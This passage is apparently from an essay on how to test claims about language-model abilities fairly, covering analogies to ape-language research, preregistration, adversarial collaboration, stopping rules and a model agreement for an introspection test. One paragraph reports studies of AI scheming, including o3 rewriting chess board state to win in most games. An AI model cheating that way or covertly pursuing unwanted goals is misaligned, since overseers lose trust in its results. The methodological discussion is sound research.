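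They also suggest that models have their own normal conditions, which may differ from ours. People misjudge a hollow mask because human vision works well for ordinary faces, and a model's failure to plan how to reverse a stack of two blocks might be similar. The suggestion is useful only if somebody defines the normal conditions independently of whether the model succeeds in them, because otherwise no failure could count against the model.

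Cappelen and Dever have a better example of how to retreat. A gang hires a safecracker, who fails to open the first safe. If the gang learns that he can open mechanical and digital locks but not biometric ones, they can still choose which banks to rob. But if all they can say is that he can go through the motions of safecracking, their claim is hard to refute and doesn't help them plan a robbery. A proponent whose model fails should likewise be able to say where it will succeed next time.

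The remaining move is to defend an old result by citing a newer model. The 2023 claim about letter-string analogies rested on GPT-3, while the later defence relied on GPT-4 with code. That defence is evidence about GPT-4 but does not explain GPT-3's failures. Forecasts can cause the same confusion. One reader at Leiter Reports reported that current models put the labels in the wrong places when asked to draw a possum and label its body parts. Another called this "probably just an engineering issue" and expected models to get it right within one to three years. That reader gave a plausible reason, that developers train the parts for vision and language separately. Even if the forecast comes true, the models that mislabelled the possum will still have failed.

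### The warning from ape language

A field can also go wrong if nobody sets a standard for what counts as evidence of an ability. Summerfield and colleagues describe this happening in ape language research. Allen and Beatrix Gardner taught a chimpanzee called Washoe 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which many people took as a newly invented compound. She may have been naming the water and the bird separately. Researchers had not worked out how often such apt pairs would occur by chance, and relied on recognising language when they saw it.

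Herbert Terrace later considered whether chimpanzees had simply learned to keep signing until they got what they wanted. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was a repeated request for an orange. The field lost most of its funding after Terrace published his results.

Summerfield and colleagues saw the same weaknesses in work up to mid-2025 on *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers do not want. In a study of cheating at chess, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the state of the board in 74% of games. Summerfield and colleagues accept this as good evidence, but the study's definition of a "hack" also covered unexpected moves, which might just be bad ones. They also suggest controls with harmless stories, because a model that wavers between conflicting instructions about shutting down may also waver between conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend.

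They concede that the comparison with apes fails in one respect, because AI models improve every few months and a study that waits for every possible control may be out of date when it appears. They also deny that the danger of scheming justifies a lower standard of evidence for it. People can take precautions against something that is only 20% likely without claiming that it has happened.

### How finely to define an ability

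Some disputes persist because the two sides use one word for different abilities. Grzankowski and colleagues call the underlying difficulty the *specificity problem*, the question of how finely to define a mental state or ability before deciding whether a model has it. For example, people usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs. If that discomfort is part of belief, a model without it has no beliefs. But even a chess computer has beliefs if a belief is whatever lets a system make simple assertions or choose between actions. In people, the discomfort nearly always accompanies the other features of belief, so we can't tell from people which features are essential.

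Reasoning raises the same problem. Suppose the invented model scores 76% on arguments with two premises and 50% on arguments with four, as its proponent predicted. A sceptic who thinks reasoning must extend to long arguments says the model cannot reason, while a proponent who thinks short ones are enough says it can. They may agree about every score the model has received or will receive, in which case they disagree only about what "reasoning" means.

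A simple check is to have each side predict the model's score on a new test without using the word "reason". If the predictions match, another experiment will not help. If the sceptic expects 50% on problems with three premises and the proponent expects 65%, they have a factual disagreement that an experiment can settle.

Claims about *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, are especially prone to this problem. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) considers the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of five ways of measuring AGI, only the one based on task performance supported the claim. Three did not, and an economic one was inconclusive without evidence about how much human work the systems replace. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may change some of these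 verdicts, but the definitions will still measure different things. *Turing cycles* (2026) sensibly concludes that human-level intelligence consists of many intertwined abilities, so a system may have it in some senses but not others.

### Agreeing on the rules beforehand

Summerfield and colleagues suggest two remedies, advance registration and adversarial collaboration. With *advance registration*, researchers publish their hypothesis, test and planned analysis before they collect data. *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), by Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens, compares ordinary psychology articles with registered reports, which journals accept before the results exist. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports. Researchers may choose registration for hypotheses they already doubt, which could explain part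 of this very large gap.

A control can be flawed even if researchers register it in advance. If Lederman and Mahowald had registered their first comparison of Qwen with another model, their plan would have included prompts of unequal length. They found this problem later and backed away from their "direct access" reading, which is an example of accepting either outcome. A registered plan should therefore allow changes if the researchers date and explain them.

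In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree design a study together. Daniel Kahneman had found that day-to-day happiness stops rising above a certain income, while Matthew Killingsworth had found that it keeps rising. With Barbara Mellers mediating, they re-examined Killingsworth's data and published *Income and Emotional Well-being: A Conflict Resolved* (2023). Happiness levelled off only among the least happy people. Kahneman's earlier questions had been good at detecting unhappiness but poor at distinguishing degrees of happiness, so the two results were compatible.

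Other collaborations have settled less. The Cogitate Consortium tested two leading theories of consciousness on 256 people, using predictions that supporters of the theories had agreed on in advance. The results, published in *Nature* in 2025, contradicted some predictions of each theory, but neither side gave up its theory. The collaboration still produced a public record of which predictions failed. This suggests that opponents should also agree in advance on what they will give up if a prediction fails.

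Researchers also need a *stopping rule*. Suppose a model lacks the claimed ability, and a researcher tests it on five equal batches of questions, checks the combined results after each batch and stops at the first significant result. With the usual 5% threshold at every check, the chance of a false positive is about 14%. A threshold of about 1.6% at every check reduces that chance to 5%. Medical researchers have used such rules for decades. The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial ended nine months early, in 1981, after the difference in deaths crossed a limit designed for repeated checks.

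Opponents should also agree on a maximum number of controls. Otherwise either side can keep changing the test until it gets the result it wants.

### A model agreement

The question of whether Qwen3-235B notices injected thoughts still needs a fairer test than Lederman and Mahowald's. Before running one, a proponent and a critic could sign the following agreement:

1. **Claim.** Under the same injections, Qwen3-235B reports injected thoughts at least 10 points more often than it agrees to false claims about itself. Neither of us will use the word "introspection" to describe the result.
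2. **Rival explanation.** Injections make Qwen more likely to agree to any odd claim about itself.
3. **Test.** We will choose the layer and strength using half of the 821 concepts from the earlier experiment, and run the test on the other 410. The critic will write five false claims, such as that Qwen has hands, in prompts that match the question about injected thoughts in length and format. The proponent may reject any claim that Qwen accepts without an injection.
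4. **Positive control.** A copy of Qwen trained to report injections must report at least 90% of them and accept fewer than 10% of the false claims. If it does not, we will repair the prompts before running the main test.
5. **Verdict.** We will calculate a 97.5% interval for the difference between the two rates, which should extend about 7.5 points either way. If the whole interval is above 10 points, the critic will accept the claim. If the whole interval is below 10, the proponent will withdraw it.
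6. **Stopping rule.** If the interval includes 10 points, we will add 1,230 new concepts, which should halve its width, and calculate it once more. If it still includes 10, we will both report that the question is undecided. Using 97.5% intervals keeps the risk of error over the two checks to 5% at most.
7. **Later objections.** Anyone who suspects another artefact must name it, predict its effect and test it on the same version of Qwen. The result will get its own line in the ledger. Results from a newer model will count only for that model.
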